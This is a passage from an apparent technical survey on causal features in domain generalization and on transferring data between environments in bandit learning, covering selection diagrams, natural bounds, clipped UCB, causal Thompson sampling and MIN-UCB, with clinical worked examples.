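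Using published research and expert advice, they sorted the features by their relation to the outcome. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. For diabetes, these features include education and past smoking. The wider "arguably causal" group adds features such as diet and obesity, which affect diabetes but can also be affected by it. High blood pressure is in neither group because it is more plausibly an effect of diabetes.

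The groups differ greatly in size:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

On all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new ones, within the margin of error. On seven tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less between domains than the causal models' accuracy did. The causal models had a smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where they essentially predicted the most common outcome for everyone. A model that always gives the same answer isn't very useful, even though a shift in its features may barely reduce its accuracy.

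We would expect some loss of accuracy with so few causal features. But the arguably causal group kept much more of the information on most tasks and still never beat the full set. The choice of which features to label as causal didn't seem to matter much either. Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, and the only ones that did significantly better than the full set were a few in one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tests, even though it is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

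Eight tasks had enough training domains to try invariant risk minimization and four other causal methods, and none of these methods improved on ordinary models with the arguably causal features. Peters and colleagues' method for finding causes through invariance found a cause in only one of six tasks. A similar search in the warfarin data established only that race, the gene VKORC1, or both affect the reward.

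In theory, causal predictors have the best worst-case performance when the data include all the direct causes and the other variables can shift without limit. Nastl and Hardt doubt that ordinary tabular data meet these conditions, but they do not conclude that the theory is wrong. They also suggest why the full models did so well. If domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others, which is the pooling argument applied to prediction.

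### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied directly in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They looked at three of the tasks where the causal models had fallen furthest behind. Many of the features labeled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while many non-causal features had a relation to the outcome that barely changed. They conclude that some labels were wrong or that hidden confounders were present.

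This weakens the result as a test of invariance. Since invariant sets can include variables that are not causes, a rule that admits only causes may discard variables that a policy should keep. The objection does not explain why methods that search for invariance also did not perform best.

Machlanski and colleagues also give an artificial example in which causal features do win. The outcome is

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise

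where x is the feature they call causal, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1 in the test, the model with all the features did better. When s was −1, the model with x alone did better. Suppose that x and r are independent. The extra squared error is then proportional to s² for the model with x alone and to (s − 1)² for the full model. The first model therefore wins only when s is below 0.5, so the relation between r and the outcome has to lose more than half its strength before it is better to ignore r. Read as a causal model, however, the equation makes r a cause of y as well. The example is really about stable and unstable features, whichever of them are causes.

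On many popular domain generalization benchmarks, ordinary training gives the highest accuracy in new domains, and models that do better in the training domains generally do better in the new ones too. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this pattern to test data that lack harmful shifts in misleading correlations. If they are right, these benchmarks could not show the benefit of a method designed for such shifts. But a benchmark built around harmful shifts would not show how often a hospital or a company would face them.

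An average over the test data can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks and found groups of similar test examples in which better accuracy in training no longer goes with better accuracy under the shift. Because they searched specifically for failures, their results are better evidence that failures exist than of how common they are. Their existence matters for a robust policy, since a group of patients on whom the policy fails can be treated as a separate environment.

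A few outcomes from the new environment could settle whether to use a doubtful feature. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study this for linear regression. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer in a new population, and nobody knows whether one of the symptoms has the same relation to the disease there. The model can use the causes alone or add the symptom. To reliably tell which version is better, a learner needs a number of cases from the new population of order

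1/Δ

where Δ is the difference between the two versions in average squared error. Leaving out constants, that is 20 cases if Δ is 0.05 and 200 if it is 0.005. With much fewer, no method can reliably match the better version.

Kostin and colleagues also show that in linear causal models, large shifts produce large differences between the candidates. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the environments differ a lot, which agrees with the example of Machlanski and colleagues. When Δ is small, the learner may choose the wrong version, but it loses little reward by doing so.

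### From predictions to decisions

None of the 16 prediction tasks involves choosing an action, and some features that helped in those tasks would not be available to a policy. In the five tasks where Nastl and Hardt could identify effects of the outcome, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. For example, high blood pressure can be an effect of diabetes, so it helps predict whether a patient already has the disease. But a policy's reward comes after its action, so the policy cannot observe effects of the reward before acting. It may still observe variables like X1 that share a hidden cause with the reward, and these can be just as unstable in a decision problem as in prediction.

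A shift can also greatly reduce a model's accuracy without harming the policy based on it, or harm the policy while barely reducing accuracy. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of patients will recover with drug A and 60% with drug B. If the true rates in a new hospital are 50% and 40%, both predictions are 20 points too high, but the model still picks the better drug. If the rates are 64% and 66%, both predictions are off by only 6 points, but the model picks the worse one. So although the failure of causal features in prediction is a reason to doubt that harmful shifts are common in such data, it does not measure how causal policies would perform.

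Testing decisions directly is difficult because ordinary records show the reward of only one action per round. The warfarin study could work out the other rewards from the right dose, and the HeartSteps study had to simulate them. With randomized experiments in several places, researchers can instead learn a policy in some places and estimate its value in others by giving more weight to the participants who happened to receive the action the policy would have chosen.

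The Michigan voting experiment and the International Stroke Trial from the last section have the necessary data, but the studies discussed there did not test policies based on invariant sets. Researchers could split the data by city or country in the same way and compare such a policy with one that uses every recorded variable.

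## Can data from other environments speed up learning in a new one?

A hospital that can run its own trials can use records from other hospitals to decide which treatments to test and how often, then correct its estimates as its own results come in. It does not need a policy that works everywhere. The new environment is called the target, and the earlier ones are the sources. The learner has data from the sources, can experiment only in the target, and is judged by its cumulative regret there.

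Old data can reduce the number of trials the learner needs, but they can also lead it to choose the wrong treatment if the hospitals differ. The learner therefore needs to know which conclusions carry over. The theory of transportability describes when one can compute a causal effect in one environment from data gathered in others. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim set it out in 2011, and later work built bandit algorithms on it.

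### Marking where two environments differ

A selection diagram is a causal graph that also marks which mechanisms may differ between two environments. For each variable whose function or hidden inputs may differ, one adds a node S with an arrow into that variable. The node indicates that there may be a difference, but not how large it is. Leaving the node out is a stronger assumption, because it means the mechanism is the same in both environments.

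Suppose a patient's age Z affects both treatment X and recovery Y, both hospitals record age, and the new hospital has a different mix of ages. The diagram is

S → Z, Z → X, Z → Y, X → Y

Age d-separates S from recovery once the learner sets the treatment, so recovery rates within each age group carry over. With an asterisk for the target, the effect of a treatment there is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P*(z)

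The first factor comes from the old records. The second is the age distribution at the new hospital, which the staff can find out without treating anyone.

In the earlier example, a drug cures 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones, and an alternative cures 60% of both. If the new hospital must give everyone the same treatment and 30% of its patients are young, the drug would cure 52%, so the alternative is better and no trial is necessary. A rough idea of the ages can be enough. If between 10% and 40% of patients are young, the drug would cure between 44% and 56%, so the alternative is still better.

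Which variable an S node points to matters more than how many S nodes there are. If the hospitals differ only in how doctors prescribe, S points to X, which does not matter to a learner that sets X itself. If one hospital has better nursing, S points to Y, and the old recovery rates may not hold. Bellot, Malek and Chiappa (2023) point out in *Transportability for Bandits with Data from Different Environments* that many differences can be harmless if they affect mechanisms irrelevant to the reward. But even two identical environments can leave an effect uncertain if there is a hidden confounder.

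### When the learner sees the context only indirectly

Reweighting by age works because age is recorded. Deng, Kyrki and Baumann (2025), in *Transfer learning in latent contextual bandits with covariate shift through causal transportability*, study a harder case in which the learner sees only an indirect measurement of the relevant context, and the distribution of that hidden context changes between environments.

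For example, suppose a disease is either mild or severe, and a test is positive for 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Treatment A cures 70% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones, while treatment B cures 50% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. At the old hospital, half of the cases were severe, so 80% of patients with a positive test had the severe form. Among these patients with a positive test, A cured 64% and B would have cured 52%. At the new hospital, only 10% of cases are severe, so 31% of patients with a positive test have the severe form. A cures 49% of patients who test positive there, and B cures 57%.

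A learner that copied the old cure rates for positive tests would start with the wrong treatment. The test and the treatments have not changed, so if the old hospital also recorded which cases were severe, the learner can transport the test's accuracy and the cure rates for each form of the disease. It then needs to re-estimate only how common the severe form is, which it can do before it sees any rewards. If a share p of cases is severe, the rate of positive tests is 0.2 + 0.6p, so a rate of 26% implies that p is 10%.

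The earlier argument for pooling data may fail when a policy sees only a measurement of the context, because a change in the distribution of contexts can then reverse the best action. The same change is harmless to a policy that sees the whole context.

### Bounds when a confounder is hidden

In the clinic example from Bareinboim and colleagues' 2026 introduction, the records omit the patients' ages. If a second clinic has the same kind of patients but lets a learner choose the treatments, the clinics differ only in how patients get their treatment, so S points to X. The first clinic's records still cannot determine either treatment's effect, however many there are.

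They do limit it. Patients who received treatment x would have had the same outcome if someone had forced x on them, so their recoveries count toward P*(y | do(x)). The records do not show how the other patients would have done on x. At worst none of them would have recovered, and at best all of them would have, which gives

P(x, y) ≤ P*(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

These are the natural bounds, from work by James Robins and Charles Manski around 1990. In the clinic, let η be 0.3, so that treatment 1 does more harm than in the earlier calculation:

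| | Recovery in the records | Bounds | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0% | 0% to 80% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 12.5% | 10% to 30% | 10% |

As before, the raw recovery rate is higher for the worse treatment. The bounds do not determine which treatment is better, but both true recovery rates lie within them.

For rewards of 0 or 1, the upper bound on an arm's mean reward is 1 minus the share of source rounds in which the arm was used and failed. Here 70% of patients took treatment 1 and did not recover, so its upper bound is 30%. An arm's upper bound is low only if the arm was used often in the source and usually failed. The interval between an arm's lower and upper bounds has width 1 − P(x), where P(x) is the share of source rounds that used arm x. The widths for K arms add up to K − 1, so at most a few arms can have narrow intervals.

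Natural bounds from a single set of observational records can never eliminate an arm before the first trial, so their benefit has to come during the trials. Eliminating an arm would require its upper bound to lie below another arm's lower bound. The upper bound is 1 minus the share of all rounds in which someone used the first arm and it failed. The lower bound is the share in which someone used the other arm and it succeeded. These are different rounds, so the two shares cannot add up to more than 1, and the upper bound cannot fall below the lower bound.

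### UCB with causal bounds

Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Transfer learning in multi-armed bandit*, studied how to use such bounds for particular graphs, including the clinic's. Their approach keeps UCB's optimistic value for each arm but clips it to the arm's interval from ℓ_a to u_a:

clipped value of a = min(max(UCB_a, ℓ_a), u_a)

The learner plays the arm with the highest clipped value. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, extend the method to general graphs. They prove a regret bound in which an arm's cost depends on its ceiling. In the table, Δ_a is the arm's shortfall from the best mean, and ℓ* is the highest floor among the arms:

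| Ceiling of an inferior arm | Regret from that arm |
|---|---|
| Below ℓ* | None, because the learner discards it |
| At least ℓ*, but below the best mean | At most a constant |
| Above the best mean | At most about 8 log T / Δ_a |

In the middle row, the learner does not know the best mean and so cannot discard these arms in advance. But an arm whose ceiling is below the best mean can be played only in a round where the best arm's own value has also fallen below that mean. Since a valid ceiling is never below an arm's true mean, this can happen only if the best arm's observed rewards have been low enough to pull its ordinary UCB value below its true mean. The chance of that in round t is at most 1/t³. Summed over all rounds, this means the learner plays the inferior arm fewer than two times on average, however long the run.

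In the clinic, treatment 1 has a ceiling of 0.3 and the best mean is 0.4. The old records therefore limit the expected loss from treatment 1 to about half a recovery in total. Without them, the main term of UCB's bound is 8 log(10,000) / 0.3, or 246 recoveries over 10,000 rounds. UCB usually does much better than this bound, but its regret keeps growing with log T.

The result depends on the size of η. For general η, the bounds on treatment 1 are 0.4 − η and 0.6 − η, so its upper bound is below 0.4 only if η is above 0.2. If η is 0.1, treatment 1 is still the worse option, but its upper bound is 0.5, so the learner has to explore it in the usual way.

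### Thompson sampling that starts from old data

An interval doesn't show which of the values inside it are more plausible. The method of Bellot and colleagues adds this information, and it works for any graph with discrete variables. It relies on the fact that a finite number of hidden types can reproduce every possible effect when the observed variables have finitely many values.

The clinic needs eight types of patient, one for each combination of the treatment a patient would naturally receive (0 or 1) and the treatments on which they would recover (both, neither, only 0 or only 1). The old records show that 70% of patients took treatment 1 and did not recover, but they do not show how many of these patients would have recovered on treatment 0.

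The learner starts with a prior distribution over the functions in the model and the frequencies of the hidden types. It updates this distribution with the old records, but only for mechanisms left unmarked in the selection diagram. In the new environment, it uses causal Thompson sampling as before, drawing a complete model from its current beliefs in each round.

Suppose the clinic has so many records that sampling error is negligible, and that every way of splitting the uncertain groups is equally likely. The calculation then gives a 79% probability that treatment 0 is best, even though no one in the records recovered on it. This is because so many patients on treatment 1 did not recover.

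The regret bound has the form

expected regret ≤ Γ√(H × T)

where H is the entropy of the learner's beliefs about which arm is best, given the old data:

H = −Σ_a p_a log p_a

and p_a is the probability that arm a is best. Γ limits how much regret the learner can incur for the information it gains. If a round yields information I_t about the best arm, its expected regret is at most Γ√I_t. The sum of these terms over T rounds is at most Γ√(T × ΣI_t), and the total information cannot exceed H because there is no more than that to learn. With K arms, Γ is at most √(K/2), so the bound becomes √(K × H × T / 2). Elahi and colleagues' bound for causal Thompson sampling has the same form, but there H comes from the prior alone.

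If H = 0, the old data identify the best arm, and the learner has no regret. If H = log K, every arm is equally likely to be best, and the bound is the same as for a learner without old data. Since H cannot exceed log K, old data cannot make the bound worse. With five arms and 1,000 rounds, the bound falls from 63 when H = log 5 to 22 when H = 0.2. In the clinic, H is 0.52 instead of log 2 ≈ 0.69, which lowers the bound by only 13%.

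Old data can help even when H is high. Suppose we know from them that one of two arms gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, but not which is which. H is log 2, the maximum, yet a few trials will identify the better arm. Bellot and colleagues therefore prove another bound based on how much the trials can still reveal about the whole model. All these bounds apply to Bayesian regret, so they give no guarantee for a learner whose prior rules out the true environment.

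Their experiments used three simulated problems, with ten repetitions each:

- In a problem with two arms, the learner had 1,000 records from an environment that differed in one context variable. It identified the better arm after about 80 rounds, compared with 300 without the records, and played it 99% of the time instead of 93%.
- In a simulated clinical trial with five doses of a blood pressure drug, the learner chose the best dose in 67% of rounds. Ordinary Thompson sampling did so in 35% and a version of UCB in 28%.
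- In an advertising problem with six ads, 500 records from another website with visitors of different ages clearly reduced regret.

In the drug trial, the learner also received artificial priors of varying precision. Regret rose with H, consistent with the bound. The learner had the correct selection diagram in all of these tests, so the results show how much the old data help when the learner knows where the environments differ.

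The method becomes computationally demanding as graphs grow. The blood pressure graph has only four two-valued variables, yet one hidden variable already needs 32 values. Park and Lee argue that such methods are infeasible for large or dense graphs, and prefer to compute bounds once, before the trials. The drawback is that their learner ignores what a trial of one arm reveals about the others, which the Thompson learner uses in every round.

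### Combining several sources

Old data often come from several places, where people ran different experiments. Take the earlier graph of diet, cholesterol and heart failure, with its hidden confounder between diet and heart failure. A survey in one city recorded diet and cholesterol but not heart failure. A laboratory trial elsewhere set people's cholesterol directly, which the new hospital cannot do. The city differs from the hospital in how people choose their diets, and the trial's participants differ in how diet affects their cholesterol. Neither difference matters to the part that each source provides:

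P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P¹(z | x) P²(y | do(z))

The superscripts 1 and 2 stand for the survey and the trial. Suppose a low-fat diet leads to normal cholesterol in 70% of people and the usual diet in 40%. Suppose also that in the trial, 90% of people with normal cholesterol avoided heart failure, compared with 60% of those with high cholesterol. Then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81% of the hospital's patients would avoid heart failure if assigned the low-fat diet, and 72% would if assigned the usual diet. The hospital still does not know how its patients would do if they chose their own diets, because that depends on which diets they would choose, so it can use its trials to find out.

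Park and Lee work out a similar formula for a graph with variables A, B, C and reward Y:

P*(y | do(a)) = Σ_{b,c} P¹(c | a, b) P²(b, y | do(a, c))

Their algorithm splits the effect of an arm into such factors and looks for a source for each one. If no source determines a factor exactly, the algorithm uses the natural bounds for that factor, which gives an interval for the arm's reward. An arm can set several variables at once, whereas Bellot and colleagues consider interventions on a single variable. The learner considers only settings of POMISs, the sets of variables that could be best to intervene on, given only the graph.

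They add two dominance bounds, which compare the best rewards of whole groups of arms. The lower bound, ℓ*, is the highest lower bound on reward among the available interventions with no redundant variables. It can come from an arm outside the POMIS list, since the best arm on the list must do at least as well.

The upper bound comes from considering interventions that the learner cannot perform. If doctors could also set blood pressure, their best achievable result could only improve or stay the same. An upper bound on the reward in that easier problem is therefore also an upper bound in the real one.

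In three simulated problems, they compared their method with UCB on the full list of arms and on the POMIS list. The table shows cumulative regret after 50,000 rounds, averaged over 1,000 runs:

| Problem | All arms | POMIS list | POMIS list with transported bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, no restrictions | 397.0 | 130.2 | 47.9 |
| Two sources, two variables that cannot be set | 220.8 | 220.8 | 85.3 |
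| Two sources, larger graph | 214.4 | 173.6 | 95.7 |

These figures are provisional because Park and Lee (2026) correct the conditions under which the bounds on a factor hold, replace the clipped UCB value and its regret guarantee, and recompute the experiments. The original figures are still useful for seeing where the savings came from.

In the first problem, one arm had a lower bound of 0.8325 and two others had upper bounds of 0.794 and 0.796, so the learner discarded those two before it began. This was possible because the source data came from an experiment with two conditions, one of which gave the lower bound and the other the upper bounds. The limit on what can be learned from a single set of observational records therefore did not apply.

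In the second problem, the upper dominance bound reduced the ceiling of one arm from 0.807 to 0.770. According to the simulated model's equations, this was the best arm, with a mean of about 0.60. Lowering the best arm's ceiling does not save any trials of the other arms. The sources determined the exact reward of not intervening, 0.484, which puts that arm in the class with constant regret. The 2026 revision therefore states that the original result did not establish a benefit from the upper dominance bound.

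In general, the upper dominance bound should add little to the 2025 regret guarantee, because an arm's regret becomes constant only if its ceiling is below the best mean, and this bound is by construction never below that mean. The bound is more useful when some arm is known to reach it. In the third problem, the source data showed that one arm always earned the maximum reward of 1, so a learner could have played it from the start and had no regret. The clipped UCB learner still had a regret of 95.7, because it kept trying other arms that might also have earned 1.

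### When the diagram omits a difference

All of these savings depend on the unmarked mechanisms being the same. Suppose treatment 1 works better at the second clinic and cures 50% of patients, while treatment 0 still cures 40%. The correct diagram has a node pointing to recovery, but the analyst leaves it out, so the learner gives treatment 1 a ceiling of 30%. The value of treatment 0 settles near 40%, so the learner almost never tries treatment 1. Even if it did and saw excellent results, it would clip treatment 1's value back to 30%. The learner loses 0.1 recoveries per round, or about 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, while ordinary UCB would have found the better treatment.

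Omitting an arrow from the causal diagram can cause the same harm. If the analyst leaves out the hidden confounder in the original clinic, the learner treats the recovery rates of 0% and 12.5% as exact effects and permanently chooses treatment 1.

The Thompson learner is less rigid because a finite number of old records rarely makes it completely certain. Bellot and colleagues expect that it will have to correct a biased starting point and that, until it does, it will earn less reward than a learner that ignored the old data.

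Differences in hidden variables are easy to overlook. If the second clinic has older patients and nobody records age, both the prescriptions and the recovery rates can differ, so the diagram needs nodes at both X and Y. The old records then give no bounds on recovery. Park and Lee warn that similar distributions of the observed variables do not prove that the mechanisms are the same.

An analyst who is unsure about the diagram can add a node or an arrow. The diagram then still allows for the true environment, so the bounds remain valid but become wider. Bellot and colleagues simulated two identical environments and let the learner allow for a difference in one context variable. The larger the difference it allowed for, the higher its regret. If the analyst marks every mechanism as possibly different, each arm's interval runs from 0 to 1 and the problem is an ordinary bandit again.

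With too few source records, the learner may discard the best arm, just as it may when a difference between environments is omitted. The 2025 algorithm treats its estimated bounds as exact, so an unlucky sample can put an arm's upper bound below its true reward. Park and Lee acknowledge this risk and leave a method that accounts for the uncertainty to future work.

Neither algorithm has a safeguard like HAC-UCB's, which compares each arm's observed average with the value implied by the causal model and stops using the model if they disagree. Adding one would require regularly trying arms that seem to be poor choices based on the old data. If an arm's ceiling is 0.30 and its true mean is 0.35, the learner would need several hundred trials of that arm to detect the error reliably.

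## Does success at one goal bring the other?

A learner that has found the best action in one environment may still choose badly in the next. A policy designed for the worst case can lose reward in every round if the worst case never happens. But some of what a learner finds out while pursuing one goal is useful for the other, and a causal model helps to identify which parts.

### No regret in one place, steady losses in the next

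Bellot and colleagues give an example of a clinical trial that tests a blood pressure drug against Alzheimer's disease. The dose X is low (0) or high (1), W is blood pressure, and Z is 1 for older patients and 0 for younger ones. The reward Y is a biomarker that should be 1. A hidden factor U, such as diet or exercise, is a fair coin. When the trial sets the dose,

W = X

Y = Z xor (W × U)

On the low dose, W × U is 0, so Y equals Z and only the older patients have a good result. On the high dose, Y is Z xor U, which is a coin toss at any age. The average reward therefore depends on the share of older patients only if the dose is low:

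| Population | Older patients | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Clinical trial | 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A learner that gave everyone in the historical population the low dose had no regret. If it does the same in the trial, its regret is 0.1 per patient, or 1,000 fewer good results over 10,000 patients.

Long experience makes this worse if the learner keeps updating its old averages. After n patients with an average of 0.6 on the low dose, it takes about n more with an average of 0.4 to bring the overall average down to 0.5. Ignoring exploration, a learner with 10,000 earlier patients would need about 10,000 new ones before it preferred the high dose.

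Reweighting by age solves the problem. From its earlier experiments, the learner keeps a separate average for each dose and age group:

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 0 | 1 |
| High dose | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Given the ages in the new population, the learner can calculate that the low dose earns 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the high dose earns 0.5, so it can switch to the high dose before treating any patients there. It doesn't need exact ages, because the high dose is better whenever fewer than half of the patients are older.

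These averages must come from rounds in which the learner assigned the dose. In the historical records, doctors chose the dose, and in this model their choice always equals U. Every patient on the high dose therefore has U = 1, so the younger ones always have a good result and the older ones never do. Reweighting the records would overestimate the high dose's value as 0.6 instead of 0.5, although this error happens to favor the right dose.

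The problem arises only because the learner gives every patient the same dose. If it can observe a patient's age before choosing a dose, the best rule is to give older patients the low dose and younger patients the high dose. This rule earns 0.8 in the historical population and 0.7 in the trial, and no other age-based rule does better in either. As in the pooling argument, a learner with no regret relative to the best policy, rather than the best single arm, would not have to relearn anything.

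Reweighting is harder if the variable that changes is hidden. In an example from Park and Lee's 2025 paper, 40% of patients in Houston and 70% in Boston have some hidden factor. A blood pressure drug succeeds for 60% of patients in Houston but only 30% in Boston. Without the drug, 40% of patients in Houston and 70% in Boston have a successful outcome. These rates follow if the outcome equals blood pressure, but the equation printed in the paper gives different ones. Although the factor can't be observed, in this model it also determines who takes a diabetes drug, so the share of patients on that drug would show how common the factor is in each city before any trial.

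### What carries over to a new environment

Lee and Bareinboim's test finds the POMISs, the sets of variables that could be best to intervene on, from the causal graph alone. A shift that changes only functions and distributions leaves the graph the same, so the list of POMISs also stays the same and still includes the best set to intervene on.

In the clinical trial, doctors can set the dose but not age or blood pressure. The POMISs are then {X} and the empty set, where the empty set means leaving the dose to the doctors. Both populations have these same POMISs, but the best dose differs between them.

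If an influence disappears in the new environment, the old list still contains a best action, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another. But if a new influence appears, the list can miss the best action. For the chain Z → X → Y without hidden confounders, the only POMIS is {X}. If the next hospital has a hidden confounder between Z and Y, leaving the system alone may be best, as in the earlier xor example, and the old list doesn't include that option.

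The list also depends on which variables the learner can set. In the Houston example, if doctors could set blood pressure directly, the only POMIS would be blood pressure together with the diabetes drug. If doctors cannot set it, according to Park and Lee, the POMISs are the blood pressure drug alone and the two drugs together. The two lists have no set in common, although the graph is the same. A hospital should therefore reuse the graph but compute its own list.

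C-UCB learns the average reward for each combination of values of the reward's parents. These averages stay correct as long as the reward mechanism does not change and no hidden confounder connects the reward with its parents. But the learner also needs the probability that each arm produces each combination in the new environment.

Suppose the reward has one parent, Z, and averages 0.9 when Z is 1 and 0.3 when Z is 0. In the old environment, arm A makes Z equal to 1 in 80% of rounds and arm B in 50%, so their expected rewards are 0.78 and 0.60. If arm A makes Z equal to 1 in only 40% of rounds in the new environment and arm B is unchanged, A's expected reward falls to 0.54 and B becomes the better arm, even though the averages of 0.9 and 0.3 are still correct.

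The table saves trials even if the learner has to estimate the new percentages itself. When it tries arm B, the reward has a variance of 0.24. If it uses the table's average reward for the observed Z instead of the reward itself, the variance is only 0.09, so it needs three-eighths as many trials of B for the same precision. It also doesn't have to wait for the reward, which helps if Z is blood pressure after a month and the reward is survival after five years.

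### Two similar conditions

C-UCB needs a conditionally benign environment, and an invariant policy needs an invariant set. Under both conditions, the reward is independent of a label once certain variables are known:

- Conditionally benign: Y is independent of the arm, given an observed variable Z.
- Invariant: Y is independent of the environment, given a set S of observed variables, when the policy uses only those variables.

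The learner, however, sees Z only after choosing an arm, which is why Bilodeau and colleagues call it a post-action context. The variables in S must be visible before the choice, since the policy uses them to make it.

Neither condition implies the other, as two examples show. In the clinical trial, the dose affects the biomarker only through blood pressure, so if the learner always assigns the dose, each population is conditionally benign with W as the observed variable. This would be true even if blood pressure occasionally failed to follow the dose. However, the average reward when W is 0 is 0.6 in the historical population and 0.4 in the trial. C-UCB would therefore be reliable within either population, but a table learned in one would be wrong in the other.

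For the opposite case, suppose a second clinic is identical to the earlier clinic where treatment A also helps in a way unrelated to blood pressure. The reward has the same distribution in both clinics, so even the empty set is invariant, and always choosing A is the best policy in both. But neither clinic is conditionally benign, and C-UCB would choose the worse treatment in both.

Testing one condition therefore provides no evidence for the other. HAC-UCB checks its assumption by comparing arms within one environment, whereas the test for an invariant set compares environments. To use one table for all arms in all environments, a learner needs a set of variables that, once known, makes the reward independent of both the arm and the environment. In the clinical trial, blood pressure and age together meet this requirement, but blood pressure alone does not.

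### What robustness costs when nothing goes wrong

The clinical trial also shows that a robust choice can do worse in the historical population. If doctors have to choose one dose for everyone, the high dose has the higher robust value, because it yields 0.5 in both populations while the low dose yields 0.4 in the worse of the two. In the historical population, however, the high dose yields 0.1 less per patient than the low dose.

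The loss from choosing robustly depends on which environments the set contains. If the share of older patients is always between 55% and 70%, the low dose is best everywhere and robustness loses nothing. If the share can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, the robust choice is the high dose, which does worse than the low dose by 0.2 per patient where the share is 70%. Including environments that could never occur can therefore lead to a worse choice for the ones that do. Avery and colleagues point out that the sets used in distributionally robust optimization can even contain negative ages.

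Whether robustness is worth the lost reward also depends on how likely the harmful shift is, which a worst-case measure leaves out. In the earlier example with the unstable variable X1, the policy that ignores X1 earns 0.80 per round. The policy that uses X1 earns 0.98 if nothing changes, but 0.65 if the link between X1 and the hidden variable disappears. Ignoring X1 then gives a higher expected reward only if the probability of this shift is above 55%. If the possible shift is instead a reversal of the link, the policy that uses X1 earns 0.33 after the shift, and the threshold falls to 28%.

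### When to freeze a policy and when to relearn

A learner that brings an old policy to a new environment can keep it unchanged or start learning again. If the frozen policy loses c per round, it loses cT over T rounds. A good bandit algorithm that starts from nothing with K arms has a worst-case regret of order √(KT). The two losses are equal when

cT = √(KT), or T = K/c²

With 10 arms and a loss of 0.1 per round, the break-even point is 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms:

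| Rounds | Loss if the policy is frozen | Loss from relearning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 316 |

The formula makes sense because a learner needs about 1/c² trials of each arm to detect a difference of c, so trying all K arms often enough takes roughly K/c² rounds. A website with 10,000 visitors a day would reach 1,000 rounds in under three hours, so relearning is practical. A clinic that treats 200 patients a year would need five years, and its patients may have changed again by then.

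The constants matter a great deal. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a standard upper bound on UCB's regret:

2K + 4√(2KT log T)

With this bound, the break-even point in the example moves from 1,000 rounds to about 414,000. UCB usually does much better than its bound, so relearning will often pay off sooner. If all nine inferior arms are exactly 0.1 worse than the best one, UCB's regret is of order log T / 0.1 for each of them, and the break-even point is about 8,100 rounds, again ignoring constants. The formula K/c² is therefore more useful for comparing situations than for predicting the break-even point itself. For example, halving the loss per round makes the break-even point four times as late under this formula.

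Causal knowledge can shorten relearning by reducing K. In the ten-variable model from earlier, with a loss of 0.1 per round, the formula gives about two million rounds for all 19,683 arms and 5,400 for the 54 on the POMIS list. The same reduction applies after every shift that leaves the graph intact, so progress toward the first goal reduces the need for a robust policy.

Progress on robustness to distribution shift can also help a learner that runs trials. If data from several environments show that a mechanism is stable, an analyst has good reason to leave it unmarked in the selection diagram that a transport algorithm uses.

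In practice, the learner doesn't know c. If the old policy is still the best one, relearning incurs regret of up to about √(KT) and gains nothing. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that no algorithm can both benefit from old data when they are accurate and do no worse than ordinary UCB when they are misleading, unless the learner knows some limit on how much the rewards may have changed.

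Their proof uses two cases with identical old data, in which arm 1 was better than arm 2 by T^(−β), where β is between 0 and 1/2. In one case nothing has changed, and in the other arm 2 has improved and is now slightly better than arm 1. The learner can tell the cases apart only by trying arm 2. A learner that benefits from the old data in the unchanged case does so by trying arm 2 less often than UCB would, so in the other case it gathers too little evidence to discover the improvement. Its regret there is at least of order T^(1−β), which is more than √T. More old data would not help, because the old data are the same in both cases.

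With a limit V on how far an arm's average may have moved, the learner can use their algorithm, MIN-UCB. It computes two optimistic values for each arm and uses the smaller one. The first is the ordinary UCB value, based on new rounds only. The second also uses the old rounds:

average over old and new rounds + √(2 log(2t/δ) / (N + M)) + V × M/(N + M)

N and M are the numbers of new and old rounds with this arm, t is the current round, and δ is a small error probability. The last term allows for the possible shift. Suppose an arm averaged 0.3 over a huge number of old rounds, and V is 0.1. Its second value is then about 0.4, so the learner can ignore the arm after one initial trial if another arm earns more than that. If V is infinite, MIN-UCB is the same as ordinary UCB.

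When the old and new distributions are known to be the same, V is 0 and each old round with an inferior arm replaces a new round with that arm. Ignoring constants, UCB tries an arm that is 0.1 worse than the best about log T / 0.1² times, which is 921 times in 10,000 rounds. If the old data include 600 rounds with that arm, UCB tries it only 321 more times, and the regret from that arm falls from 92 to 32.

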